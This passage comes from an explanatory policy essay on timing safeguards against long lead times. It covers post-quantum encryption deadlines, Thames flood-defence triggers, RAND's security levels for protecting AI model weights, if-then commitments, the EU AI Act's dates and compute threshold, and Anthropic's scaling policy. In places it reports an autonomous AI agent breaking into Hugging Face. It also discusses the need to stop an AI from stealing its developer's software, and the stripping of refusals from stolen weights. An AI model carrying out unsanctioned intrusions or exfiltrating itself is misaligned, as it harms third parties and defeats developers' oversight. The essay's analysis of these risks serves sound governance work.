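The new estimates probably contributed to the American order, given the timing, but the order doesn't mention them. It gives two reasons, the threat from large quantum computers and the risk that adversaries are collecting data now, and both applied equally when the deadline was 2035. Regenscheid (2026), a March presentation on NIST's plans, still showed the general dates of 2030 and 2035 from the 2024 draft, and NIST kept both in October.

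By Mosca's inequality, an earlier machine changes the answer mainly for organisations like the building firm. If the expected date moves from 2035 to 2030, Z falls from about nine years to four, and the firm, with its six years, goes from being in time to being late, whereas the hospital was already late. The order moved the deadlines for the most sensitive systems, although the revised estimates might have seemed a reason to move those for ordinary systems instead. That can still be sensible, because attackers who get the machine earlier will read more recent secrets, which usually do more damage.

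Setting a deadline does not by itself shorten the lead time. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports NIST as saying that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, and that the new deadlines "leave little margin". NIST published the first post-quantum standards in August 2024, which gave agencies a little over six years to meet the first of the 2030 deadlines. Many have barely prepared. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether 24 of them had listed their vulnerable encryption, worked out the funding they needed and tested the replacements. None had fully done all three, as MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports. An agency that has not listed its encryption cannot estimate Y, the one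 number in the inequality it should be able to work out itself.

The deadlines also assume that the replacement works. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a mathematical method that weakens the case for two of the main post-quantum standards, one for agreeing keys and one for signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the method does not break the standards in practice, but that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* reports that a quantum computer could use the method, and that outside reviewers regard the threat as largely hypothetical for now. In a worse precedent, two researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, in 62 minutes without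 a quantum computer.

Two days after Anthropic's disclosure, the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to move faster. It also stressed crypto-agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the system around it. An organisation with this ability has a small Y for every later change, so it depends less on forecasts, including those of which method will fail. The NCSC responded to the American advisory by repeating its existing timetable, emphasising the need to complete the most urgent work by January 1, 2031.

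### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a North Sea storm pushes a high tide towards the city. Large defences like this can take decades to put in place. The barrier began operating in 1982, nearly thirty years after a storm surge in 1953 killed more than 300 people in eastern England.

As the sea rises, the barrier and the river walls will eventually give too little protection. Nobody knows when, because the rise depends on future emissions and how quickly ice sheets melt. In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, the Environment Agency worked mainly with a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but it also checked its options against an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme case at once might have meant spending billions on walls that London never needed, while building only for the expected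 case could have left the city with defences that were hard to extend.

The agency used *adaptive pathways*, one of several methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty. Planners first list the possible defences, such as higher river walls, an improved barrier or a new barrier further downstream. They estimate the highest sea level at which each would give enough protection. They then work out which sequences of defences, or pathways, are possible, since an early choice can make a later one cheaper or rule it out. The planners carry out the steps that nearly every pathway needs, keep land free for later steps, and choose between the remaining options as the measurements come in.

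Each choice has to come before the sea reaches the critical level, because the defence takes time to build. If a defence is adequate up to a level T, the sea rises by r a year and the replacement takes L years, the planners must decide by the time the sea reaches

T − r × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the barrier is adequate until the sea is 60 centimetres higher than today and that replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, it will rise by 24 centimetres during those 30 years, so planners must decide to replace the barrier by the time the sea has risen 36 centimetres, in 45 years. If it rises by 12 millimetres a year, they must decide by 24 centimetres, in 20 years. The planners don't have to know today which rate is right. After ten years, the sea level will be four centimetres higher under the faster rate than under the slower one, and tide gauges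 can show which rate is closer a decade before the earlier decision is due.

The agency monitors indicators such as sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes, and it revises the plan about every ten years. The first full review led to the updated plan of 2023, under which the agency must decide by 2040 whether to upgrade or replace the barrier, and the result must be in operation by 2070. The 2012 plan had set that decision for around 2050 with the same completion date, so the agency now allows about thirty years for design, permission and construction instead of twenty.

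The review also brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier, from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls can hold back the smaller high tides by themselves, so the barrier can stay open more often. Every closure wears the gates and leaves engineers less time for maintenance, and closures will become more frequent as the sea rises. The plan worked as intended, since a review moved the dates decades before the walls were due. The dates in the plan are estimates of when the sea and the defences will reach the agreed conditions, and the agency can move them again.

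### Deadline or trigger

The NCSC sets a deadline based on how long the work takes, while the Environment Agency waits for a measurement before deciding, largely because the two threats give different amounts of warning. A rising sea gives decades of notice on a gauge anyone can read. A government or company might build a codebreaking machine in secret. Attackers are also already storing encrypted messages, so even a public announcement years ahead would come too late to protect some of those messages.

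Waiting for a trigger is safe only if the warning time is longer than the lead time. For that, the variable has to change slowly compared with the building work and be easy to measure well. Planners also need to know the level at which the danger begins, as London's engineers do because they know the height of their walls to the centimetre.

AI mostly fails these conditions. The usual candidate for a gauge is the time horizon, but its reading depends heavily on the tasks used, and nobody knows which reading most thresholds correspond to. The horizon also rises quickly. With a lead time of L and a doubling time of d, the trigger for a threshold H has to sit at

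H ÷ 2^(L/d).

Suppose the labour ministry's threshold is a time horizon of one working month, or about 170 hours, and that the horizon doubles every four months. The full income scheme takes three years, which is nine doublings, so the trigger has to be set at 1/512 of the threshold, or about 20 minutes. In the spring of 2026, testers measured a model's horizon at more than three hours, at a success rate of 80%. Models had therefore passed the trigger before the ministry thought of setting one, and on these figures the scheme will not be ready when the threshold is crossed. A trigger that low would have been a poor one anyway, because a system's ability to do 20-minute tasks gives little evidence about when another will manage month-long ones.

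The ministry needs only six months to set up the crude payments. That is one and a half doublings, which puts the trigger at about 60 hours. Officials could plausibly watch for that, though they should set it lower to allow for faster progress. If the doubling time fell to three months, a 60-hour trigger would give them only four and a half months. On the Thames, a change in the rate of sea-level rise shows up over decades, within a lead time that is also decades long. METR, by contrast, measured the speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic only after it had happened.

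The people who measure a risk can also have an interest in the result. An AI company that reports that its model has crossed a capability threshold may have to delay its own product, whereas nobody gains much by reporting that the Thames is lower than it is.

The deadline method suits AI better where a measure takes years, but it requires someone to know what to build and roughly how long that will take. Organisations that want to replace their encryption can install finished standards, even if one of those standards later proves weaker than its designers hoped. The ministry is in a similar position, since governments have written benefit laws and built earnings registers before. A company that wants to be sure a highly capable model shares its aims has no finished method to use, so a deadline can make it start the research but does not show when the research will succeed.

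Some effects of AI move slowly enough for a trigger to work. Layoffs may come years after the threshold is crossed, and statistical offices can count the firms that have bought the systems and stopped hiring. If adoption takes five years, the ministry could tie part of its scheme to the share of firms that have replaced staff, and still have time to build it. Such a trigger would not help a planner worried about cyberattacks, because a single copy of a capable model can carry one out on the day someone first uses it.

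## Protecting model weights: a safeguard that takes years to build

An AI company can restrict what people do with a dangerous model as long as the model runs only on computers that the company controls. It can train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and it can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. These safeguards fail if someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere.

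The thief would need the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns during training and that determine what it can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has the weights avoids that expense and can run the model for less than half a cent per 750 words, by the report's estimate. With some further training, they can also stop it from refusing requests. The company cannot get the copy back. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

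### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. They defined each level by the strongest attacker a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who aim at nobody in particular | Not specified |
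| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

With independent layers, an attacker who gets through one still has to defeat the others. The top two levels differ mainly in effort. The leading states can mount standard operations more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful.

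According to RAND, a company that made security a priority could complete most of the urgent first steps within about a year, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people use them. The measures needed against the most capable states (SL5) "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". The five years is an example, not an estimate from a detailed schedule, and RAND gives no separate lead time for each security level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. It expected companies to need help from national security agencies, and it saw no feasible way to protect a model from these states while the model was interacting with the internet.

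The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. A company can protect itself in much less than five years if the first group is right, but five years will not be enough if the second is. A planner should therefore treat the lead time as uncertain too, although so far only the crossing date has had a probability distribution.

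### Where the years go

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from AI companies. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), covers only the measures that a company has to plan years ahead.

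In an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". A company at SL3 still has most of the work ahead of it, because cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, according to RAND.

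Chips are probably the hardest part to speed up. An AI chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the draft standard calls for chips that can keep the surrounding computer out of their memory, encrypt what they send to one another and resist tampering. Current chips do only some of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still depends on a separate processor. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and an AI company can influence a design only while the chipmaker is still planning it. A company that offers more money later still has to wait for the next generation. AI companies may be able to work around the chipmakers by running only programs they have verified cannot leak data, but this could make the software harder to build.

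Money helps more with buildings, because a company can pay for extra shifts or build at several sites at once. The draft adapts the rules for rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, generally without windows, and during construction builders should install shielding against stray radio signals. A company that has just finished an ordinary data centre may therefore have to rebuild much of it.

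Staff vetting depends partly on the government. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five grades of clearance may enter the secure areas unescorted, and even they must go in pairs. A company can hire more investigators to interview candidates and their referees, but it cannot buy access to intelligence agencies' information about the candidates. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether companies will need classified contracts or new legal powers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that the US government could give AI developers more access to its own vetting and security-testing programmes. That would take a political decision, and companies cannot control when it is made.

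The company also has to redesign its software to keep the weights in an isolated enclave that runs only tested and signed code. More engineers could speed up the rewriting, but they could not guarantee a solution to every problem. For example, the company must screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt its models, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues say it will take research breakthroughs.

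A company can do much of this work in parallel, so the slowest part sets the lead time. If the chips take four years and the buildings take three, halving the construction time would not help the company reach SL5 any sooner.

Once the system is running, it also slows down research. Staff cannot write and test code interactively inside the enclave. A physical limit on how much data can leave the enclave might prevent the company from training one model across several sites. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The secure network has no outside connection, so the company could not serve customers from it. The task force accepts this because it expects the value of the best models to come increasingly from the research they do inside the company. Even so, a company that switched to SL5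 before its rivals might lose its lead, which could cost more than all the construction.

### Why a trigger at the threshold comes too late

Many AI companies have tied their security to if-then commitments, an idea METR helped to develop in 2023. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director (Painter, 2025), explains that a company is meant to halt further development if tests show that a model has a dangerous capability and the required security is not ready.

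Painter finds this elegant because people can agree on a commitment without agreeing on dates. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away has no reason to object, since the company doesn't have to do anything until then. This works for a safeguard that takes a few weeks to set up. But if the safeguard takes five years, a company that waits for the test result must either halt for five years or go on without it. To avoid both, the company has to start building long before any test justifies the expense. The sceptic then has good reason to object, and people who disagree about dates will also disagree about when to start.

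Painter recognizes that companies may reach a dangerous capability while the safeguards are "not available or not ready". He thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else is crossing theirs. METR's original proposal let a company continue if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would only make it worse. The company then had to notify the authorities, call for state intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter wants clearer terms for this exception, since nobody has settled what would count as calling for intervention. Above all, he wants to prevent companies from pretending that they have the risk under control. He hopes that governments would step in if several companies admitted that they could not slow down alone.

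Small companies have a further problem. Someone told Painter that a firm with 30 employees might have to halt its research and put the whole team to work on security. A large company could follow the same security rule by hiring a new department.

The trigger can also go off late. Companies have mostly argued that their models are safe because the models fail certain tests, and Painter expects such tests to become harder to write. METR spent months creating research tasks that take human experts eight hours, and by early 2025 AI models were already doing about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. If a company notices a year late that its model has crossed the threshold, the weights go without protection for a sixth year.

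If-then commitments are still useful for long projects. Painter has seen them lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers realise that missing security could one day delay their next model. These managers in effect treat the threshold as a deadline, which *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) openly recommends. At a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues agreed on two thresholds for AI that does AI research. By the second, when AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities with little computation or human help, developers should be able to stop well-funded attackers, and the AI itself, from stealing their software. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and say that most safety practices need over two years of preparation.

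The NCSC's deadline is 2035, but an AI company that must protect its weights before a capability threshold is crossed has no fixed date to plan around. It still needs to estimate the probability of crossing the threshold by a given date to decide when to begin.

### A five-year safeguard and a one-in-five chance

Suppose that SL5 takes five years to build and that a company sees a 20% chance of crossing the capability threshold within that time. If it starts building now, there is a 20% chance that the safeguard will be late. If it waits until it crosses the threshold, the safeguard will be five years late, unless the company stops work in the meantime.

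SL5 is still worth having if it comes late, because the company will keep training more capable models, and each year without SL5 is another year in which someone could steal the latest one. The useful quantity is therefore the expected number of years between crossing the threshold and completing SL5.

Putting off the start by one year adds a full year of exposure if the crossing comes at any point in the first five years. If it comes during the sixth, the delay adds half a year on average. With a 4% chance of a crossing in the sixth year, the expected addition is

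0.20 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.22 years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each year of exposure carries a 10% chance of a theft that does 100 billion in damage. A year of exposure then costs 10 billion in expectation, and delaying the start costs 2.2 billion. The company should start now unless waiting would save more than 2.2 billion.

The calculation depends on the 20% chance of a crossing within five years, but not on how that chance is spread over those years. Whether the crossing comes in the first year or the fifth, a delayed start makes the exposure a year longer. A forecast of the exact year within that period would therefore not help the company decide whether to start, but evidence that the chance was really 2% would help a great deal, because the delay would then cost only a few hundred million.

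All this assumes that a thief who gets one dangerous model would still gain by stealing the next. If the thief needs only the first and steals it immediately, a late safeguard prevents nothing. Delaying the start then matters only if the threshold is crossed in the sixth year, as in the start-now rule for the labour ministry.

Most of the damage from a theft would also fall on people outside the company. If the company expects to bear a tenth of the damage, the delay costs it only 220 million. It will therefore wait if waiting saves it 500 million, even though society loses four times that amount. Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of security rules from American industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and found that overseers had introduced them because they thought market forces were not enough. The researchers expect legally enforced standards to give the strongest security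 for AI, at the highest cost to developers, and voluntary cooperation the weakest.

If the company starts the whole project now, there is an 80% chance that the crossing will come after the safeguard is finished, or never. Meanwhile, the company would be paying for buildings it did not yet need, and its research would be slower.

Building in stages avoids much of that burden. The task force wants companies to do the slow work now so that they can put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The ministry would do much the same by passing its law and building its register first. The company would still have to pay for chips and buildings early, but its researchers could work at normal speed until the last stage, and a trigger would need to give only six months' warning. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before moving to the next, but says a company that has to climb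 several levels within a few years may need to begin the slowest measures from the higher levels immediately.

A company can also delay training, as Anthropic has done with one model. How long it has to wait depends on how much of the security work is finished. If a model looks close to crossing the threshold after four years of building, the company has to wait one more year, or less if it can speed up the last stage. If it has built nothing, it has to wait five years, and it is hard to imagine a company doing that while its rivals carry on.

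Some gap may be unavoidable. Even if the company in the example starts today, there is a 20% chance that the threshold is crossed before SL5 is ready, and the gap would then last two and a half years on average. The expected exposure is therefore half a year, which costs 5 billion on the same invented figures. The company can reduce the risk with the measures that take about a year, which would at least stop weaker attackers. The gap also matters less if a rival has already published an equally capable model, because a thief would then gain little from the weights.

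Even with its weights protected at SL5, a company could still lose the techniques that make its models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these techniques. A company cannot keep them inside an enclave, because they are spread across its code, documents and staff's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A state that learned them would still need chips and money to train its own model, so protecting the weights would slow it down but might not stop it.

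The gap may open soon. The task force designed its standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, before the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. If that forecast is right, even a company that began the slow work in 2025 will have to choose between delaying its models and running them with weaker protection.

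## The EU AI Act: the lead time of a law and its demand for forecasts

The labour ministry allowed three years for its whole income scheme, including the law. The EU's AI Act took longer than that just to enter into force. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties have been starting in stages since then, according to the law firm Cooley. The last of them will start in 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

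### From proposal to duty

Much of the Act is about *high-risk systems*, meaning AI that firms and public bodies use for sensitive purposes such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit or running a medical device. A separate chapter covers *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the main dates for high-risk systems but did not change those for general-purpose models.

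| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Same | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Same | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

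The old and new dates for high-risk systems are sixteen months apart for stand-alone systems and twelve for products, according to the explainer *EU AI Omnibus*. The EU deliberately left a year between the start of the duties on general-purpose models and their enforcement. This gave companies time to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

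When the Commission proposed the Act, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write a plausible paragraph but often failed at simple instructions. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during negotiations and agreed on it in December 2023. The leading model was then GPT-4, which could pass professional exams but seldom finished a long task unaided. The Commission gained its enforcement powers 32 months after that agreement. By then, models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

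Nobody knows what AI will be able to do when the Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. These duties cover software that ranks job applicants. If the forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect faster progress are right, AI will around then become able to do the jobs people are applying for.

### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, a firm that sells recruitment software must manage the risks of its product and make it accurate enough. The EU relies on *harmonised standards* to turn such duties into specific tests and documents, and a firm that follows the standards is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and still had not finished three years after the request.

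In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, instead of on a fixed date. They would begin no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, dropped this condition and made the latest dates the fixed starting dates (A&O Shearman, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that businesses gain certainty, but that the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again.

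The trigger would have started the duties earlier if the standards had come early. But companies that must comply with the standards help write them, so they could have delayed the duties by working slowly, at least until the latest date. The tide gauges on the Thames don't have this weakness. With a fixed date, companies gain nothing by delaying the standards and may have to comply without guidance. If a firm needs a year to redesign its product once it has the standard, the standard has to appear by December 2, 2026.

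Other aids are unfinished too. In July, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) listed guidelines on risk management and quality management among the documents the Commission had yet to issue. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but is taking comments on it until January 15, 2027.

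The Omnibus only just arrived in time. If it had slipped past August 2, the original duties would have applied. Negotiations failed on April 29, 2026, and succeeded on May 7 after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council adopted the text on June 29, and it was published on July 24, "at the very last minute", according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the Act, though amending a law is much easier than writing one.

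Rules that need no technical standard can also start sooner. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that from December 2, 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts seven months after the political agreement.

### A trigger based on computation

For general-purpose models, the Act avoids having to date a capability threshold. Its strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm, apply only to models with *systemic risk*, meaning those with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic (the exact wording is quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). California's law sets its threshold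 at 10^26.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. A company can usually calculate this date before training begins. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second do 4 × 10^18 together, so they reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Nobody can calculate in this way when a model will become able to help design a weapon. The Act's threshold provides early warning because companies plan their training compute in advance, but compute is not a measure of danger.

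CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. Because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays fixed, more and more models cross it without being near the frontier.

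The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models raised this problem in July 2025. In a statement accompanying the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the strictest rules. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above the threshold within a few years.

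The threshold also misses some models that may be dangerous. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so any fixed threshold goes out of date, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Specialised models can also be powerful well below the threshold. ESM3, a biology model, used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission can still decide to place such a model in the systemic-risk class, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Act would allow this for ESM3. However, the Commission would first have to notice the model, and the automatic threshold was supposed to save it that work.

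Computation after training doesn't count towards the Act's threshold. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the Act nor the American order that once used a similar threshold imposes any duty based on this extra computation. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion could matter a great deal if a company spends months using its most capable model to speed up its own research before any customer sees the model.

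The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would exempt many ordinary models from the strictest rules, but also more models like ESM3. In July 2025, the drafters of the safety code urged the Commission to act, but in September 2026 *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10^25.

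The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes considering a model's capability together with its results on safety benchmarks. That would come closer to measuring danger, but such benchmarks are still at an early stage, and companies could no longer calculate in advance whether the rules apply to a model. Even the amount of computation is hard for outsiders to check, because regulators rely on the figures that companies report.

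### Asking companies when they expect the next tier

The AI Office asks for forecasts through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. According to Soares, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

Under the Code's safety chapter, each signatory writes a *framework* describing how it manages systemic risks. The signatory divides most of these risks into tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. For each risk with tiers, it also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

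The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" instead of a single date, and a company may base them on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A company that believes it cannot predict an exact date must still give an estimate, but it can make the estimate as wide as its uncertainty.

A probability distribution is more useful to a regulator than a range. Suppose a company expects to reach the next cyber tier between 2027 and 2031 and needs eighteen months to build the safeguards. The range doesn't show whether the chance of reaching the tier during those eighteen months is 5% or 50%. At 5%, the company could reasonably start building the safeguards now and continue its research, but at 50% it should expect to have to hold back a model.

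The AI Office would need to know the eighteen months as well as the probability, but the Code does not require a framework to include the lead time of its safeguards. The Code does require a signatory to act before proceeding if the risk is likely to become unacceptable "soon", but it does not specify how soon. A year's notice is plenty for a safeguard that takes a month, but far too little for the top level of weight security, which takes perhaps five years.

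Companies must also make their best efforts to collect information for these estimates after a model is on the market. They reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and earlier if they have reason to think one no longer works. These early reviews will probably matter more, since forecasts can change considerably within a few months.

### What the public can see

The AI Office receives each framework unredacted within five business days of its approval. The public gets at most a summary. Companies have to publish one only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove commercial secrets from it. The absence of a public date therefore does not show that a company has made no estimate.

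METR has published a sample framework that companies can copy, which includes a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" (METR, 2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of some kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but publishing a policy does not oblige a company to publish its forecasts.

OpenAI went on to publish a Frontier Governance Framework that covers the Code. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the framework's third tier for cyberattacks as a system with tools that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help. This description is fairly specific about what would count as crossing the threshold. A regulator that also had OpenAI's timeline estimate could later check whether the estimate was accurate, but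 the public could do so only if OpenAI published it.

Signatories discussed forecasting with the Commission in March 2026 and considered combining companies' estimates into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A pooled forecast could let companies share information without revealing their individual plans, but an average can mislead a regulator worried about the first dangerous model. If five companies each have a 20% chance of reaching a tier within a year, the average is 20%, but the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, if their outcomes are independent. Competitors tend to speed up together, which lowers the figure, but it would still usually be well above 20%.

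### Was the law too slow?

The attack on Hugging Face came days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained of Europe's silence. When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, viewed the Act's timing more favourably, saying "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

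Virkkunen is partly right. The 2021 proposal did not anticipate general-purpose models, but the Act that entered into force in 2024, two years before the attack, listed duties for them. The Commission was unable to fine anyone in July because the original Act included a grace year, not because of the Omnibus, which did not delay those duties. The grace year was a reasonable concession to companies facing new rules, but the models improved quickly during it.

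The Commission used its new powers within a month. On August 29 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, including questions about security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders that month, urging them to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations and fines to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' statements about their computation and test results.

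The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. An earlier enforcement date would have achieved little if there had been too few people to use the powers.

The high-risk delay is harder to defend as an adjustment to new evidence about AI. Legislators had learned that the standards were late, which had no bearing on whether recruitment software had become less likely to reject people unfairly. The EU had fixed its deadlines before the standards existed, whereas NIST published its first post-quantum standards before it drew up the American schedule for adopting them.

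Some delay was sensible, because firms would otherwise have spent money guessing what the standards would require. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause in regulation. But the effects of the delay will last longer than sixteen months. Under the Act's grace period, most systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this rule. A later start lets more systems qualify for the grace period, and some may stay on the market for years. Legislators could have limited this effect by keeping the August 2026 date for duties that firms can meet without a finished standard, such as keeping records of what a system does.

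The standards could be late again. If legislators wanted to postpone the December 2027 duties a second time, and the amendment took as long as the Omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027.

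## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: safety margins and the promise to pause

The EU set fixed starting dates for its rules and then had to move some of the dates. An AI company can instead tie its rules to what its own models can do, so that the rules take effect when a model becomes dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023, and that eleven others have followed. Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

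### Tripwire, safeguard and delay

Anthropic's policy was an early set of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such commitments, explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. His main example concerns AI that gives expert advice on weapons.

A developer first names a *tripwire*, a capability that makes new safeguards necessary. In the example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer promises that determined users will reliably fail to get this advice from such a model, and that terrorists will be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. If the developer cannot yet ensure both, it must not deploy or even store the model. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing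 development when warning signs appear, because a developer that waited for certainty would already be storing the dangerous model.

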